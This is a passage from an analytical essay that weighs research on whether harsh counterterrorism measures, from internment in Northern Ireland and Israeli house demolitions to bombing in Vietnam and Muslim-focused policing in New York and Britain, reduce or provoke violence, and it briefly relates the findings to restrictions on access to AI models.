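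In 1976 the government began treating newly convicted paramilitaries as ordinary criminals, a policy known as "criminalisation". They lost a special status that had let them live much like prisoners of war. Under "Ulsterisation", introduced the same year, the local police and locally recruited soldiers took over much of the army's work. The study treats the two policies as a single intervention, so its results don't show which one was responsible for the increase in risk. Criminalisation is hard to reconcile with the idea that only broad measures provoke a backlash, because it applied to convicted offenders, yet many republicans saw it as an attempt to deny that their cause was political. Prisoners protested for years, and ten of them died on hunger strike in 1981.

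The last two measures were ambushes by the SAS, a British special forces regiment. At Loughgall in May 1987, soldiers killed eight armed IRA men who were attacking a police station, along with a civilian who was driving past. The study found no clear effect on the risk of attacks. In Gibraltar in March 1988, soldiers shot dead three IRA members who were planning a car bomb but were unarmed at the time, and the risk of attacks rose. The difference fits Sherman's theory that punishment provokes defiance when people consider it unfair, since shooting men during an armed attack is easier to defend than shooting unarmed people. But the Loughgall ambush also killed more than twice as many IRA members, and the loss of their skills may have offset any anger it caused.

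### Why internment and Motorman could differ

Internment and Motorman were both heavy-handed, and both mainly affected Catholics. Internment did little at first to reduce the IRA's ability to attack. Many IRA leaders lived across the border in the Irish Republic or had gone into hiding. The opening raids detained only 55 IRA men, so 55 equally able recruits could have replaced them. But Motorman took away the IRA's safest bases all at once. Under the break-even formula, even a modest backlash could cancel internment's small reduction in attacks, while Motorman could have angered many people and still reduced violence.

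The grievances also differed in kind. When soldiers dragged an innocent man from his bed, he and his relatives had a personal injury to resent. Motorman put soldiers on everyone's street but did not single out hundreds of families in this way. The government had also warned the public that an operation was coming, and the IRA mostly left without a fight. Ten days earlier, on Bloody Friday, IRA bombs had killed nine people in Belfast, which probably made it harder for the IRA to win sympathy.

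Most accounts attribute the failure of internment to poor intelligence. Edward Heath, the prime minister who approved it, later called the information "hopelessly out of date", and the army's own history of the conflict makes the same criticism. History Ireland's *Internment, August 1971* calls this explanation erroneous. The dispute matters because, if intelligence was the problem, an accurate list of suspects might have made internment work. Williams points instead to the Irish government's refusal to take part in 1971. Internment had succeeded in 1939–45 and 1956–62, when the Irish government also interned suspects, leaving them no refuge across the border. The same measure can therefore succeed or fail depending on whether its targets can escape it.

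With one case of each kind, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered most.

### Doubts about the estimates

Violence was already rising when internment began. Williams counts over 300 explosions and 320 shootings in the first seven months of 1971. The government acted because of that rise, so reverse causation could account for part of the apparent backlash. A hazard model compares the waits between attacks before and after a date. If the waits were already getting shorter, the model will make any measure introduced at that point look harmful unless the researchers also allow for the trend. For Motorman, the bias probably makes the operation look more effective than it was. The army moved in during the worst year of the conflict, just after a wave of bombings, and violence might have declined somewhat anyway.

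The measures also overlapped with each other and with other events. Internment was still in force during Motorman. On Bloody Sunday, 30 January 1972, paratroopers in Derry fired on a march against internment and killed 13 people; a fourteenth died later. Some of the anger over Bloody Sunday may have been an indirect result of internment, but much of it was surely due to what the soldiers did that day. An estimate for the period after August 1971 combines the effects of internment and the shootings. Ten days after the Gibraltar shootings, a loyalist gunman killed three mourners at the IRA members' funeral in Belfast. The increase in attacks that spring may have been a response to either event.

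Other versions of the analysis give similar results, though they are not independent of it. Insurance Journal's *Study Questions Effectiveness of Efforts to Deter Terrorism* (2006) describes an earlier version that tested five interventions and found a significant increase in attacks after three. Raven Korte's thesis, *Is Counter Terrorism Counterproductive?*, used the same method on 3,328 attacks by Northern Irish groups between 1969 and 1992. After five of the six interventions, at least one group became more active. This is an easier test to pass than a rise in republican attacks as a whole, because an increase by any one of several groups counts. Thousands of attacks allow quite precise estimates of changes in their timing, but there were only six interventions, and each happened once.

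The frequency of attacks is also an incomplete measure of harm. The study links the policies of 1976 to a higher risk of attack, but *Violence in Northern Ireland, 1969*, from CAIN, an online archive on the conflict, describes a downward trend in civilian deaths after 1971–76 and a dramatic fall in the deaths of regular British soldiers. Local police and part-time soldiers made up a growing share of the security forces' dead, partly because Ulsterisation had put them in the place of regular soldiers. Attacks could therefore have become more frequent but less deadly. But the same source also refers to firm evidence that the security forces' actions frequently raised the level of violence.

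### Recruitment after internment

Attack counts cannot show whether internment created attackers, because the IRA could also respond to internment by ordering its existing members to carry out more attacks. Figures on who joined and when would help, but they are scarce. According to the academic article in *Who Were The People Who Joined The IRA?* (The Broken Elbow, 2019), there are few adequate accounts of the IRA's membership beyond personal recollection and anecdote.

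The recollections at least agree, even though they come from people on opposing sides. Séanna Walsh, a former IRA member, said that the war between the IRA and the army in nationalist areas really started after internment. Walsh had an obvious reason to blame the British, but Jackie McDonald, a leading loyalist, did not, and he named internment and Bloody Sunday among the events that "swelled the ranks of the IRA". A lieutenant colonel who had commanded a British battalion called internment "a complete disaster" that turned many friendly nationalists against the army. Williams quotes all three. In an interview for a 1989 article by the sociologist Robert White, another republican described an "incredible sense of outrage" after Bloody Sunday, and then returning home to join Sinn Féin, the IRA's political ally. Testimony of this kind often fails to distinguish joining a political party from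 joining an armed group, which is a much bigger step.

The location of the violence is stronger evidence. Before internment, the IRA had carried out only two killings of intended targets outside Belfast and Derry, both in 1970. MI5, the domestic security service, had suggested limiting any internment to Greater Belfast, but the government carried out raids across Northern Ireland. The conflict then spread to rural areas that had seen little violence. A trend already under way in the cities cannot easily explain that spread. IRA men who had fled Belfast may have carried out some of the rural attacks, which would be displacement, but Williams also cites reports that the Tyrone IRA gained members after the arrest and alleged mistreatment of a local teacher.

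Internment also affected the wider Catholic community. CAIN estimates that 7,000 people, most of them Catholics, fled their homes in the following days, and says that support for the IRA increased. Although internment was aimed at the IRA, it may also have helped to build a loyalist armed movement. As IRA violence grew, loyalists formed the Ulster Defence Association in September 1971, and by 1972 it had some 40,000 to 50,000 members. Most of them never killed anyone, so the figure is a better measure of sympathy than of the number of willing attackers.

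Some historians cited by Williams think internment was more effective than its reputation suggests. They credit it with producing useful intelligence and with the arrest of senior republicans such as Gerry Adams and Brendan Hughes, and by 1974 the losses were hurting the Belfast IRA. An official inquiry claimed that the harsh interrogations had helped identify up to 700 IRA members and those responsible for about 85 unsolved incidents. If these claims are right, internment removed IRA members faster but also brought in recruits faster. Williams concludes that the added recruitment outweighed the gains. This is also the most common view, but it rests on judgement because nobody has counted both the members lost and the recruits gained.

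### Repression in democracies and autocracies

Britain was a democracy using harsh measures against some of its own citizens. In *Repression Hurts*, Daxecker and Hess tested whether the effect of such measures depends on the type of government, using data on 539 terrorist groups in 85 countries from 1976 to 2006. They argue that harsh measures reduce a democratic government's legitimacy, so people stop giving it information and more of them support or join the group. An authoritarian government has less legitimacy to lose and can hide much of what it does.

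They also used a Cox model, but the event was the end of a terrorist group, so a higher hazard is good news for the government. They scored repression from 1, where political imprisonment and torture are rare, to 5, where terror affects the whole population. They scored regimes from −10 (fully authoritarian) to +10 (fully democratic). In their main model, each extra point of repression multiplies a group's chance of ending by

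1.121 × 0.976^(democracy score)

This comes to about 0.88 for a full democracy, where repression helps groups survive, and about 1.21 for a mildly authoritarian state with a score of −3, where it helps end them. The effect reverses at a score between 4 and 5. When repression rises from 1.5 to 4.5, the chance that a group will end in a given period falls by 33% in the democracy and rises by 76% in the authoritarian state. In a related model, a group's expected lifespan rises from 13 to 21 years in the democracy and falls from 25 to 13 years in the authoritarian state.

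Repression had no significant effect in a model that included regime type but assumed that repression worked the same way under every regime, presumably because the two tendencies roughly cancelled out. Studies that average across very different settings can hide such effects. Of the 322 groups that ended in the period, 94 reached a political settlement and 21 achieved their goals. In democracies, more repression went with fewer settlements and more victories for the group, although 21 victories is a small number to analyse. Repression there made no significant difference to how often the government won outright.

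Reverse causation is a concern here too, since a democracy may resort to repression because it faces an unusually durable enemy. Daxecker and Hess control for group size, but they have only one size figure for each group's whole life, so they cannot tell whether repression made it grow. Their scale also measures how a state treats its population in general, not how it responds to a given group. At level 4, murder, disappearances and torture are a common part of life. The study provides little evidence about milder measures such as identity checks.

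The authoritarian result doesn't clearly support harshness either, even on practical grounds. Daxecker and Hess note that Chechen rebels fled Russia's crackdown to neighbouring republics. In Egypt, repression helped force a ceasefire on armed groups but may also have added to the discontent that brought down President Hosni Mubarak in 2011.

### Attacks on American targets after 2001

*What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, Gaibulloev and Sandler's review of research by economists and political scientists, finds that many counterterrorism policies have backfired or shifted attacks elsewhere. In *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad*, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2020) looked for a different kind of backlash, asking whether attacks on American targets overseas became deadlier after the United States began its worldwide campaign against terrorism in 2001.

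A time-series analysis of attacks on American targets from 1994 to 2013 compared those before and after October 2001, allowing for the tendency of each period to resemble the one before. The share of attacks that killed someone rose from 23% before that date to about 64% afterwards. Excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, where American troops were fighting wars, the rise was 18 percentage points, which was still significant. The lethal share of attacks on non-American targets did not change significantly, so a worldwide trend towards deadlier terrorism is an unlikely explanation.

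Hsu and his co-authors conclude that American counterterrorism created a more lethal threat, but the lethal share of attacks can rise without any increase in the number of deadly attacks. If 23 of 100 attacks were lethal and better security prevented 64 of the nonlethal ones, the lethal share would rise to 64% (23 of 36). The researchers themselves suggest that tighter security may have reduced the number of attacks and left mainly the deadliest. That would be a success for prevention, or at worst a change of method by people who were already attackers. The campaign also included invasions, drone strikes, arrests and guarded embassies, and a single before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

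An earlier study by the same team gives some reason to think the defensive part of the campaign worked. In *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018) tested whether tighter security inside the United States had pushed attackers towards American targets abroad, and found no support for this.

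## Collective and targeted force in Israel, Chechnya and Vietnam

The first internment raids in Northern Ireland mostly caught men who did not belong to the IRA, and many people blame internment's failure on that. If they are right, force should reduce attacks when it targets known offenders and increase them when it falls on whole communities. Researchers have tested this in several wars, most thoroughly in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

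Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, treat a potential attacker as someone weighing two options. In their account, a person attacks when

p × U(y − F) + (1 − p) × U(y) > q × U(x + G) + (1 − q) × U(x)

On the left, y is what the attacker hopes to achieve, F is the penalty and p is the chance of suffering it. On the right, x is life as it is, G is a reward for staying peaceful and q is the chance of receiving it. U is how much the person values each outcome. Arrests raise p. A curfew makes life worse for everyone in a town, whether or not they attack, so it lowers x and makes staying peaceful less attractive.

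But collective punishment may also raise F, because a fighter who cares about his community suffers when it is punished. Dugan and Chenoweth thought this could be a much heavier penalty than any imposed on one offender. The theory therefore allows collective force to either discourage or encourage fighting.

### Israeli actions and the attacks that followed

Dugan and Chenoweth built a record of Israel's actions by running software over 243,448 Reuters articles from 1987 to 2004. Assistants then checked the entries by hand and corrected errors in about 30% of them. The final list had 6,070 actions, over 90% of them towards Palestinians. Each action had a score from 1 (full concessions) to 7 (force intended to kill), with 1 to 3 counted as conciliatory and 5 to 7 as repressive. Dugan and Chenoweth classed an action as targeted if it was meant to single out guilty or suspected people, and as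 indiscriminate if it directly affected people whom nobody suspected.

They compared each month's actions with the number of Palestinian attacks in the following month, adjusting for attacks in the previous four months. Neither kind of repression had a significant effect over the whole period. They then analyzed the First Intifada (the 1987 to 1993 uprising), the calmer years of the Oslo peace process, and the Second Intifada separately. Their coefficients for the Second Intifada imply the following changes.

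| Israeli action | Average number per month | Change in next month's attacks per extra action | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repressive, targeted | 6.9 | +2.1% | No |
| Repressive, indiscriminate | 23.0 | +2.0% | Yes |
| Conciliatory, targeted | 1.4 | −4.0% | No |
| Conciliatory, indiscriminate | 6.7 | −5.4% | Yes |

The table gives no reason to think that Palestinians reacted differently to indiscriminate and targeted repression. The two estimates are practically the same size. The estimate for targeted repression is less precise, so targeted repression may have had no effect, but it may also have backfired more than indiscriminate repression did.

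In the Oslo years, targeted repression looked worse than indiscriminate repression, which had no significant effect on attacks. Taken at face value, the coefficients imply that a month with three targeted repressive actions, about the average, was followed by roughly 2.4 times as many attacks as a month with none. There were only about three attacks a month at the time, so a few months with many attacks could have strongly influenced the estimate.

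The coding also limits what the study can show about harshness, because a threat, a curfew and a missile strike each count as one repressive action.

Dugan and Chenoweth put more weight on their findings about conciliation, but these are also uncertain. Over the whole period, attacks peaked after months with about eight conciliatory actions and declined as the number rose further. The published coefficients imply that attacks fell below the level expected after a month without conciliation only when there were more than about 16 such actions, over twice the average. A partial replication, *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence* (2022), used a different kind of source and found no support for the effect of conciliation. It argues that governments in an intense conflict publicise their concessions and try to conceal repression, so counts based on news reports overstate conciliation relative to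 repression.

Israel often acted in response to attacks, which makes it harder to tell whether repression caused violence or the reverse. Dugan and Chenoweth controlled for earlier attacks. Hsu and McDowall (2020), in *Examining the state repression–terrorism nexus*, used a model in which repression and attacks in Israel could each influence the other, and still found that repression could escalate violence. The effect depended on how broad the repression was, what kind of target the attackers chose and whether the attacks were deadly, so averaging across all repression and all attacks could hide it.

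### House demolitions

During the Second Intifada the Israeli army demolished houses for two reasons, which allowed economists to compare a targeted and an indiscriminate version of the same measure. Punitive demolitions destroyed the homes of suicide bombers and of people the army suspected of involvement in attacks. Precautionary demolitions destroyed houses because of their location, and the army did not accuse the residents of anything. For example, it cleared houses along Gaza's border with Egypt to stop weapons smuggling through tunnels.

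Nobody can punish a suicide bomber who has succeeded, so the threat to his family's home is meant to raise F for a bomber who cares what happens to his relatives.

Even punitive house demolitions were only loosely targeted, since most of the people who lost their homes were relatives of the suspects. The army demolished 628 houses as punishment, and 4,073 people lived in them. According to figures cited by Fallah (2023) in *No, Punitive House Demolition Does Not Reduce Suicide Bombing*, 47% of the suspects were already dead and 32% were in prison.

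Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, matched the demolitions to the home districts of 150 suicide bombers. They tested whether more demolitions in a district were followed by fewer bombers from that district the next month, controlling for the district's usual level and for differences between years. Each punitive demolition reduced the expected number of bombers by 5.9%, and an increase of one standard deviation, about two houses, reduced it by 11.7%. The effect faded after a month, and demolitions elsewhere in the region made no significant difference. Precautionary demolitions seemed to have the opposite effect. Each one raised the expected number of bombers by 5.1%, compounding to 48.7% for an increase of one standard deviation, about eight houses.

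This 48.7% increase is a fragile result. It depends on leaving out Rafah, the district on the Egyptian border, which had over half of the precautionary demolitions but produced only one bomber in the whole uprising. With Rafah included, the coefficient is about a third as large and not significant. It also loses significance when the economists count bombers by home town instead of district. The data on precautionary demolitions cover only 2004 and 2005, when there were 28 bombers. Nearly all of those demolitions took place in Gaza, while most of the uprising's bombers came from the West Bank.

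Fallah, an economist at Palestine Polytechnic University, challenges the finding that punitive demolitions reduced bombings. He argues that allowing for differences between years is not enough, because the conflict changed from month to month. In the spring of 2002 the Israeli army sent 30,000 troops into the main West Bank cities, where they arrested and killed militants and destroyed bomb workshops. Punitive demolitions then became more frequent and bombings became rarer, and the military operation may explain both. When Fallah compared districts within the same month, the estimated effect of a punitive demolition shrank by about two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

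Fallah concludes that the true effect is zero, but his estimate is too imprecise to establish that. For two extra demolitions, it is compatible with anything from a 17% fall in the number of bombers to an 11% rise, a range that includes the original 11.7% fall. Comparing districts within a month would also miss any effect that changed every district together, as could happen if news of demolitions frightened or enraged people throughout the territories.

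Israeli officials have also disagreed about the policy. An army committee recommended ending punitive demolitions in 2005, and Fallah writes that the committee had found them ineffective. Udi Shani, the general who led the committee, told The New Republic that it had made no such finding. He said most of the military and security professionals wanted to continue the demolitions because families had turned in relatives who were planning attacks. The government resumed the demolitions in 2014. The Supreme Court rejected a petition against them from human rights groups, relying partly on an early version of Benmelech and colleagues' research.

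Evidence on public opinion gives some support for distinguishing punitive from precautionary demolitions. *When Deterrence Backfires* (Freedman and Klor, 2023) found that punitive demolitions had no clear effect on Palestinians' political views, while precautionary ones made views in the same district more radical. This result concerns sympathisers more than willing attackers. Klor also co-wrote the study of bombers, so the two studies are not fully independent.

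### Killings, arrests and the unseen stock of attackers

None of these studies estimates how many people were willing to attack. Kaplan and colleagues tried to, using a model of the "terror stock", the number of people available to plan and carry out suicide bombings. Nobody can observe this number, so they inferred it from the bombings themselves. In simplified form, the model works like this:

expected bombings = stock × attack rate

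next month's stock = this month's stock + recruits − members killed, jailed or lost in attacks

Suppose a stock of 100 people produces ten bombings a month. The army kills two of them, and the next month there are 11 bombings. If the attack rate is still one bombing per ten people, the stock must have grown to 110. The two killings and the deaths of the ten bombers had cut it to 88, so 22 people must have joined. The researchers apply this reasoning to three years of data to estimate how much recruitment follows a killing.

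The bombings increased until March 2002 and then fell steeply until the end of 2003. In the model, preventive arrests account for most of the fall, while targeted killings are linked to extra recruitment. Unexpectedly, recruitment was associated only with the deaths of suspected terrorists, not with those of Palestinian civilians. This is the reverse of what the theory of targeting predicts, because the deaths that seemed to provoke people were those of the army's intended targets.

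The model's weak point is its treatment of the attack rate. If existing members respond to a killing by bringing forward attacks they had already planned, bombings will rise even though nobody has joined, and the model will count the rise as recruitment. This is realistic because Palestinian factions made a point of attacking soon after such killings. The distinction may not matter for public safety at first, but attacks that were merely brought forward should leave a quieter period later, whereas new recruits remain in the pool.

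In January 2002 the Israeli army killed Raed al-Karmi, a militia leader in the Palestinian movement Fatah. Fatah then joined other factions in suicide bombing, and a wave of 20 suicide attacks followed. According to Fallah, none of the attackers came from Karmi's home district, so a study that looked only at the victim's district would have found no backlash. Fatah's turn to suicide bombing also suggests that a killing can change the decisions of an organisation that already has willing members, without radicalising anyone.

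Other research on targeted killings has mixed results. *Tactical Prevention of Suicide Bombings in Israel*, a follow-up by three of the same researchers, again found more bombings after killings, but it used data from the same years. Benmelech and colleagues found no consistent effect. Neither did Hafez and Hatfield, according to Kirchofer's summary in *Targeted Killings and Compellence*. Jaeger and Paserman found that killing leaders reduced actual violence.

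The results for arrests are much more consistent. Fallah estimates that from May 2002, each additional arrest in a district lowered the expected number of bombers from that district the next month by about 2%. He finds no significant effect for the uprising as a whole, which he attributes to there being fewer arrests before the army entered the cities. Arrests averaged 180 a month before then and 485 afterwards.

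The authorities made more than 25,000 of these arrests during the uprising, about 170 for every suicide bomber. Many of the detainees may have belonged to armed groups in other roles, but the campaign was still broad. It nevertheless appears to have reduced bombings, perhaps because soldiers who controlled the cities could gather intelligence and reach the organisers. During internment in 1971, by contrast, many IRA leaders were out of reach.

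### Shelling in Chechnya and bombing in Vietnam

The Israeli studies are all limited because the army chose where and when to act. Two studies of much deadlier force are closer to experiments, but they reach opposite conclusions.

During the second Chechen war, Russian artillery crews shelled villages with little regard for whether rebels were there. Their doctrine called for harassing fire at irregular times and places, so that rebels could not predict it, and some of the soldiers were drunk. The political scientist Jason Lyall recognised that this made the shelling almost random. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), he paired shelled villages with unshelled ones that were similar in characteristics such as population, poverty and altitude. He then compared how rebel attacks changed over the following 90 days.

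Attacks in the shelled villages fell by 24% relative to the others. Deadlier or more destructive shelling did not lead to more attacks. Dugan and Chenoweth cite Lyall's result to support their suggestion that collective force can deter terrorism more than punishing individuals does.

Matching accounts only for differences that a researcher can observe. If the crews tended to spare villages that were about to become more violent, for instance because informers lived there, shelling would look more effective than it was. The 90-day window is also short for studying recruitment, since a bereaved teenager may not take up arms for years. Lyall's data show where attacks took place, but the attackers may have come from elsewhere, so fewer attacks in a village do not imply fewer attackers from it. A man from a shelled village could join the rebels and fight somewhere else, and many rebels did leave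 for neighbouring republics.

Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin studied American bombing in South Vietnam in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018). American advisers there answered questionnaires about the security of each hamlet. A computer turned the answers into a score between 1 and 5 and rounded it to a whole number, and military planners saw only the rounded score. A hamlet with a score of 2.49 became a 2 and one with 2.51 became a 3, although their security was practically the same. Planners were more likely to bomb the hamlet with the lower rounded score, so comparing hamlets just below a rounding threshold with those just above it isolates the effect of the bombs.

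The bombing strengthened the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents it was meant to weaken. Compared with no bombing, an average amount of bombing raised the chance that a hamlet had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, when the average chance was 38%. It also raised the chance of a Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians by about nine points. Bombing could also lead to more bombing, because lower security reduced a hamlet's next score, and a lower score made further bombing more likely.

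Dell and Querubin also compared the two sides of the border between two military regions. The US Army relied on overwhelming firepower on one side, while the Marines on the other put more effort into winning over villagers, for example by stationing small teams among them. Insurgent attacks were more common on the Army's side, and people there had worse opinions of the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. This comparison is less convincing than the one based on rounding, because the Army and the Marines differed in many ways besides firepower.

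The rounding method measures the effect of bombing only for hamlets near a threshold, and much of the information about what happened afterwards came from the same advisers' questionnaires. Bombing also weakened local government, so a guerrilla squad may have appeared because nobody was left to keep it out, not because more villagers wanted to fight. Still, Benmelech and colleagues cite an earlier study of the air war, by Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), that also found indiscriminate bombing counterproductive.

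The Vietnam study has the stronger design, because an arithmetical rule determined the grades, while the Chechnya study has to assume that tired or drunken soldiers fired at random. Still, both results could be correct. Lyall looked for attacks within three months, but Dell and Querubin could follow hamlets for longer and observe whether insurgents had organised there. Shelling may suppress attacks for a few months in the place it hits and help the insurgency later or elsewhere. The Viet Cong also had a political organisation that could turn angry villagers into local fighters, whereas the Chechen rebels were fewer and under heavy pressure. No study has tested these explanations directly against each other, and two wars are too few to do it.

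### What follows for milder restrictions

Killing suspects is the most precisely targeted measure but has a mixed record, while mass arrests, which swept up thousands of people, have the most consistent one. This evidence does not support a simple rule that targeted force works and collective force backfires. The kind of force seems to matter as well as how precisely it is targeted. An arrest removes someone without producing a martyr, and it may yield information about the next attack. Bombing and precautionary demolitions removed few identified attackers, so even a modest backlash could make them counterproductive. That reasoning favors targeting because it is more efficient, whether or not collective measures anger people more.

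These effects are a poor guide to the size of any backlash against restrictions that injure nobody. Bombing can kill a family's child or destroy its home, which no apology can undo, and may also leave the insurgents as the family's only protection. Someone who fails an identity check for a powerful AI model loses access to a tool and may be able to appeal. Angry people in Gaza or the Mekong Delta also had armed organisations nearby that were ready to train and equip them, which most people annoyed by a software company do not have.

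Mild restrictions could still create attackers, because they can reach far more people than a bombing campaign. If a rule affected 100 million people and turned one in a million of them towards violence, it would create 100 attackers. Studies of war cannot show whether the true share is one in a million, one in a billion or zero.

Curfews are the measure in this research most like an ordinary restriction, although people can lose their jobs and schooling during a long one. Benmelech and colleagues found that each additional day of curfew in a month was associated with about 6% more suicide bombers from the district, which they interpreted as backlash. But they compared curfews and bombers in the same month, and the army often imposed curfews in the places that bombers came from. When Fallah used the previous month's curfews, the association was no longer statistically significant.

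## Counterterrorism policing of Muslims in the United States and Britain

Police work among Muslims in Western cities after 2001 was far milder than shelling or curfews, but it affected many people whom nobody suspected of a crime. In New York, plain-clothes officers listened to conversations in cafés. In Britain, teachers reported pupils whose remarks worried them. Several research teams have asked Muslims what they think of such policing and whether they would help the police. Other researchers have tested whether people who distrust the authorities are more likely to support or commit political violence.

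### New York's Demographics Unit

In 2003 the New York Police Department set up a small team, the Demographics Unit. Its officers, many of whom spoke Arabic or Urdu, visited cafés, restaurants, bookshops and mosques in Muslim neighbourhoods. They noted who owned each place and who gathered there, and wrote down conversations they overheard. They did not need to suspect anyone to do this. The department worked from a list of 28 "ancestries of interest", most of them from countries with large Muslim populations. Other parts of its intelligence division ran informants inside mosques and Muslim student groups.

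The Associated Press exposed the unit in 2011. The following year Thomas Galati, who led the intelligence division, testified that the unit's reports had never produced a lead or started a terrorism investigation in his roughly six years there. He argued that the map was still useful because it would show officers looking for a newly arrived suspect where people from his country gathered. The officers had also gone into New Jersey, where the attorney general found no breach of state law. The department closed the unit in 2014, and the city later settled lawsuits brought by Muslims the police had watched.

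The department's inspector general examined a sample of its more formal investigations of political activity and reported in 2016 that more than 95% mainly concerned Muslims or activity associated with Islam. The police had valid grounds for opening these cases, but more than half the time they kept investigating after their authorisation had expired.

The Demographics Unit seems to have stopped no attacks, so its break-even backlash, like that of the telephone records programme, was close to zero. Galati's defence has some merit, because a map meant for emergencies may go unused for years. But the police could have made much of that map from census data and business directories, without writing down anyone's conversation.

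### Prevent

Prevent is the part of Britain's counterterrorism strategy that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists. The government expanded it after suicide bombers killed 52 people in London in 2005, and at first directed money to areas with many Muslim residents. Since 2015, schools, universities, hospitals, councils and prisons have had a legal duty to help prevent people from being drawn into terrorism. Staff can refer anyone who worries them. The police assess each case, and a local panel may then offer voluntary support, such as a mentor. In the year to March 2024, about 7% of the 6,922 referrals led to such support.

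Critics say that a referral to Prevent feels like a punishment, though it is not one, and that fear of being referred stops Muslims from speaking freely. Maina Kiai, then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, warned in 2016 that Prevent could end up promoting extremism by stigmatising and alienating people. Kiai was predicting a backlash and did not attempt to measure one.

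Prevent's best-known defender is William Shawcross, whom the government appointed to review it. He concluded in 2023 that its aims were right and much of its work was good. He mainly criticized it for drifting into general care for vulnerable people and for paying too little attention to Islamist extremism, which accounted for 22% of referrals in 2020–21 but 80% of the police's live terrorism investigations. Several civil liberties groups boycotted his review because they did not consider him impartial.

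Another complaint is that Prevent lets dangerous people go. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024, was referred to Prevent three times as a schoolboy. Officials closed his case each time, partly because he had no clear ideology, and an official review later judged that they closed it too early. Figures in the Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026) suggest that such outcomes are common. At least 65% of referrals of children from schools and colleges were sent back to an education setting.

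Prevent received about 10,000 referrals between October 2024 and October 2025. *Storbritannien henviser flere til antiradikaliseringsprogram* (B.T., 2026) puts the total just under 10,000, up 37% in a year, while *Radicalisation : une hausse record des signalements au Royaume-Uni* (Europe 1, 2026) puts it above 10,000. Children aged 11 to 15 made up 36% of those referred. Among referrals that involved an ideology, the largest group concerned the extreme right (*UK reports record numbers referred to anti-radicalisation scheme*, CNA, 2026). Prevent is therefore no longer mainly a programme about Muslims, although many Muslims still see it as one.

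The record number of referrals could mean that more young people are becoming radicalised, that teachers have grown more cautious since Southport, or that the public trusts the scheme more. Greater trust is the least likely explanation, because most referrals come from public bodies with a legal duty and few from relatives or friends. Neither Prevent's critics nor its defenders can say how many attacks it has stopped or provoked, because nobody has compared similar people with and without it.

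### The cost of losing tips

A measure can do harm without adding anyone to the pool of motivated attackers. Relatives, friends and neighbours are often the first to notice that someone is planning violence, and if they stop telling the police, more attacks will succeed. In the terms of the break-even formula, the success rate depends on tips:

success rate = success rate without tips × (1 − share of plots noticed × share of those reported)

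Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year, and half would succeed if nobody reported them. People close to the attackers notice half of the plots and report 60% of those they notice, and every report stops the plot. Seven attacks then succeed each year. If resentment of the police cuts the reporting rate to 30%, 8.5 succeed. Growing the pool of attackers by 21% would have the same effect, but here nobody has become more willing to attack.

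People do give such tips. Sustainable Security's *The Case for Community-Led Counterterrorism* (2017), which presents legal scholar Aziz Huq's argument, draws on cases in which people acted against a threat without prompting from the state. In almost every case, daily contact had given them better knowledge or more credibility than officials had. Their efforts sometimes failed because they were not forceful enough or because the state did not follow through. In November 2009, for example, a Nigerian banker warned the American embassy about his son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab. Five weeks later, the son boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear, but the bomb failed to explode properly.

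American law enforcement officials said in 2016 that Muslims had repeatedly reported fellow Muslims who they feared were turning to extremism, according to *Charles Kurzman*, a collection of Religion News Service stories linked to the sociologist of that name. More than a decade of intrusive policing had therefore not ended cooperation, though it may have reduced it.

Whether people report someone can depend on how they expect the authorities to behave. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against modern technology from 1978 to 1995. The FBI identified him only after his brother David recognised his ideas and phrasing in a published manifesto. David hesitated to report him, partly because he feared his brother might be executed. People who oppose AI could face a similar choice about someone in their own movement, and they may be less likely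 to come forward if officials have been monitoring all critics of AI.

### The 2009 interviews in New York

*Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing* (Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq, 2010) compared two explanations of why people are willing to help the police. The instrumental explanation is that people cooperate when they expect to gain from it, because they think the threat is serious, believe the police are effective or hope to avoid more intrusive policing. The normative explanation is that they cooperate when they consider the police fair and legitimate.

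Interviewers telephoned 300 randomly selected Muslims in New York City between March and June 2009, in English, Arabic, Urdu or Bengali. The response rate was 47%. Most respondents were immigrants, with the largest groups from Bangladesh and Pakistan. The researchers had held open-ended interviews with 100 Muslims the year before to help write the questions.

They measured cooperation with one set of questions about general help, such as encouraging others to work with the police or volunteering for patrols, and another that described eight situations and asked how likely the respondent would be to report each one. Nearly everyone (96%) said they would probably report a person they overheard discussing a plan to plant explosives. The figure was 68% for someone reading religious literature the respondent considered extremist, and 48% for someone who left a mosque without explanation. Most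 of the differences between respondents therefore concerned ambiguous signs, many of which would turn out to be innocent.

The researchers then estimated how strongly each belief was associated with each outcome after accounting for all the other factors. A coefficient of 0.27, for example, means people who scored one standard deviation higher on a belief scored, on average, 0.27 of a standard deviation higher on the outcome.

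| Respondent's view | Police are legitimate | Willing to help police generally | Willing to report threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police carry out policy fairly | 0.26* | 0.27* | 0.07 |
| Officials consult the community when making policy | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.19* |
| Police would catch a plotter | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| The risk of a major attack is serious | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Society discriminates against Muslims | 0.00 | −0.22* | −0.18* |
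| Being American matters to me | 0.16* | 0.12 | 0.28* |

*Statistically significant.

Perceived fairness was the best predictor of general cooperation, and the instrumental beliefs added little. Respondents' religiousness made no significant difference. The fairness questions alone explained 10% of the variation in general cooperation and 9% in willingness to report threats.

The evidence on reporting, which matters most for stopping attacks, is less clear. The fairness of officers' conduct was not significantly associated with reporting once the other factors were included. Consultation was, but with only 300 respondents, the difference between its coefficient (0.19) and the one for police effectiveness (0.12) could easily be due to chance. The strongest predictors were identifying with America and preferring order to freedom (0.25), and police cannot easily change either.

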